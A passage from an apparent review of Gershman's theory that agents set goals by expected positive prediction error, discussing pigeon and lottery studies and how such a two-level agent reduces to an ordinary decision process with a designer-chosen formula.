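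Gershman connects this to evidence that people and animals value surprise. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons could choose an option that always gave food or one that gave food half the time, with a coloured light that signalled the result in advance. They preferred the uncertain option, although it gave half as much food. Gershman suggests that the pigeons underestimated the uncertain option's value, which made the prediction error positive. He suggests that in other cases, such as when people avoid medical tests, they overestimate instead. These explanations are plausible, but a theory that can assume either error after the fact is hard to refute without separate measurements of what the subjects expected. He also cites a 1978 study in which lottery winners were no happier overall than other people, but a much larger Swedish study in 2020 found that big prizes raised life satisfaction for years.

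The proposal is also difficult to put into practice. To choose the right maze, the agent has to predict how much better it will do than it currently predicts. If it could do that accurately for a particular maze, it could correct its estimate, and the prediction error would disappear. It might still learn from experience which kinds of maze tend to turn out better than expected.

Such an agent has no permanent list of goals, so no one could predict its behaviour by reading a reward function. But Gershman points out that the two levels can always be rewritten as a single ordinary decision process, with the agent's state included in the description of the world. The formula for choosing goals then serves as the reward function. The designer still has to choose that formula and the value of α, and a mistake in either would affect every goal the agent sets.
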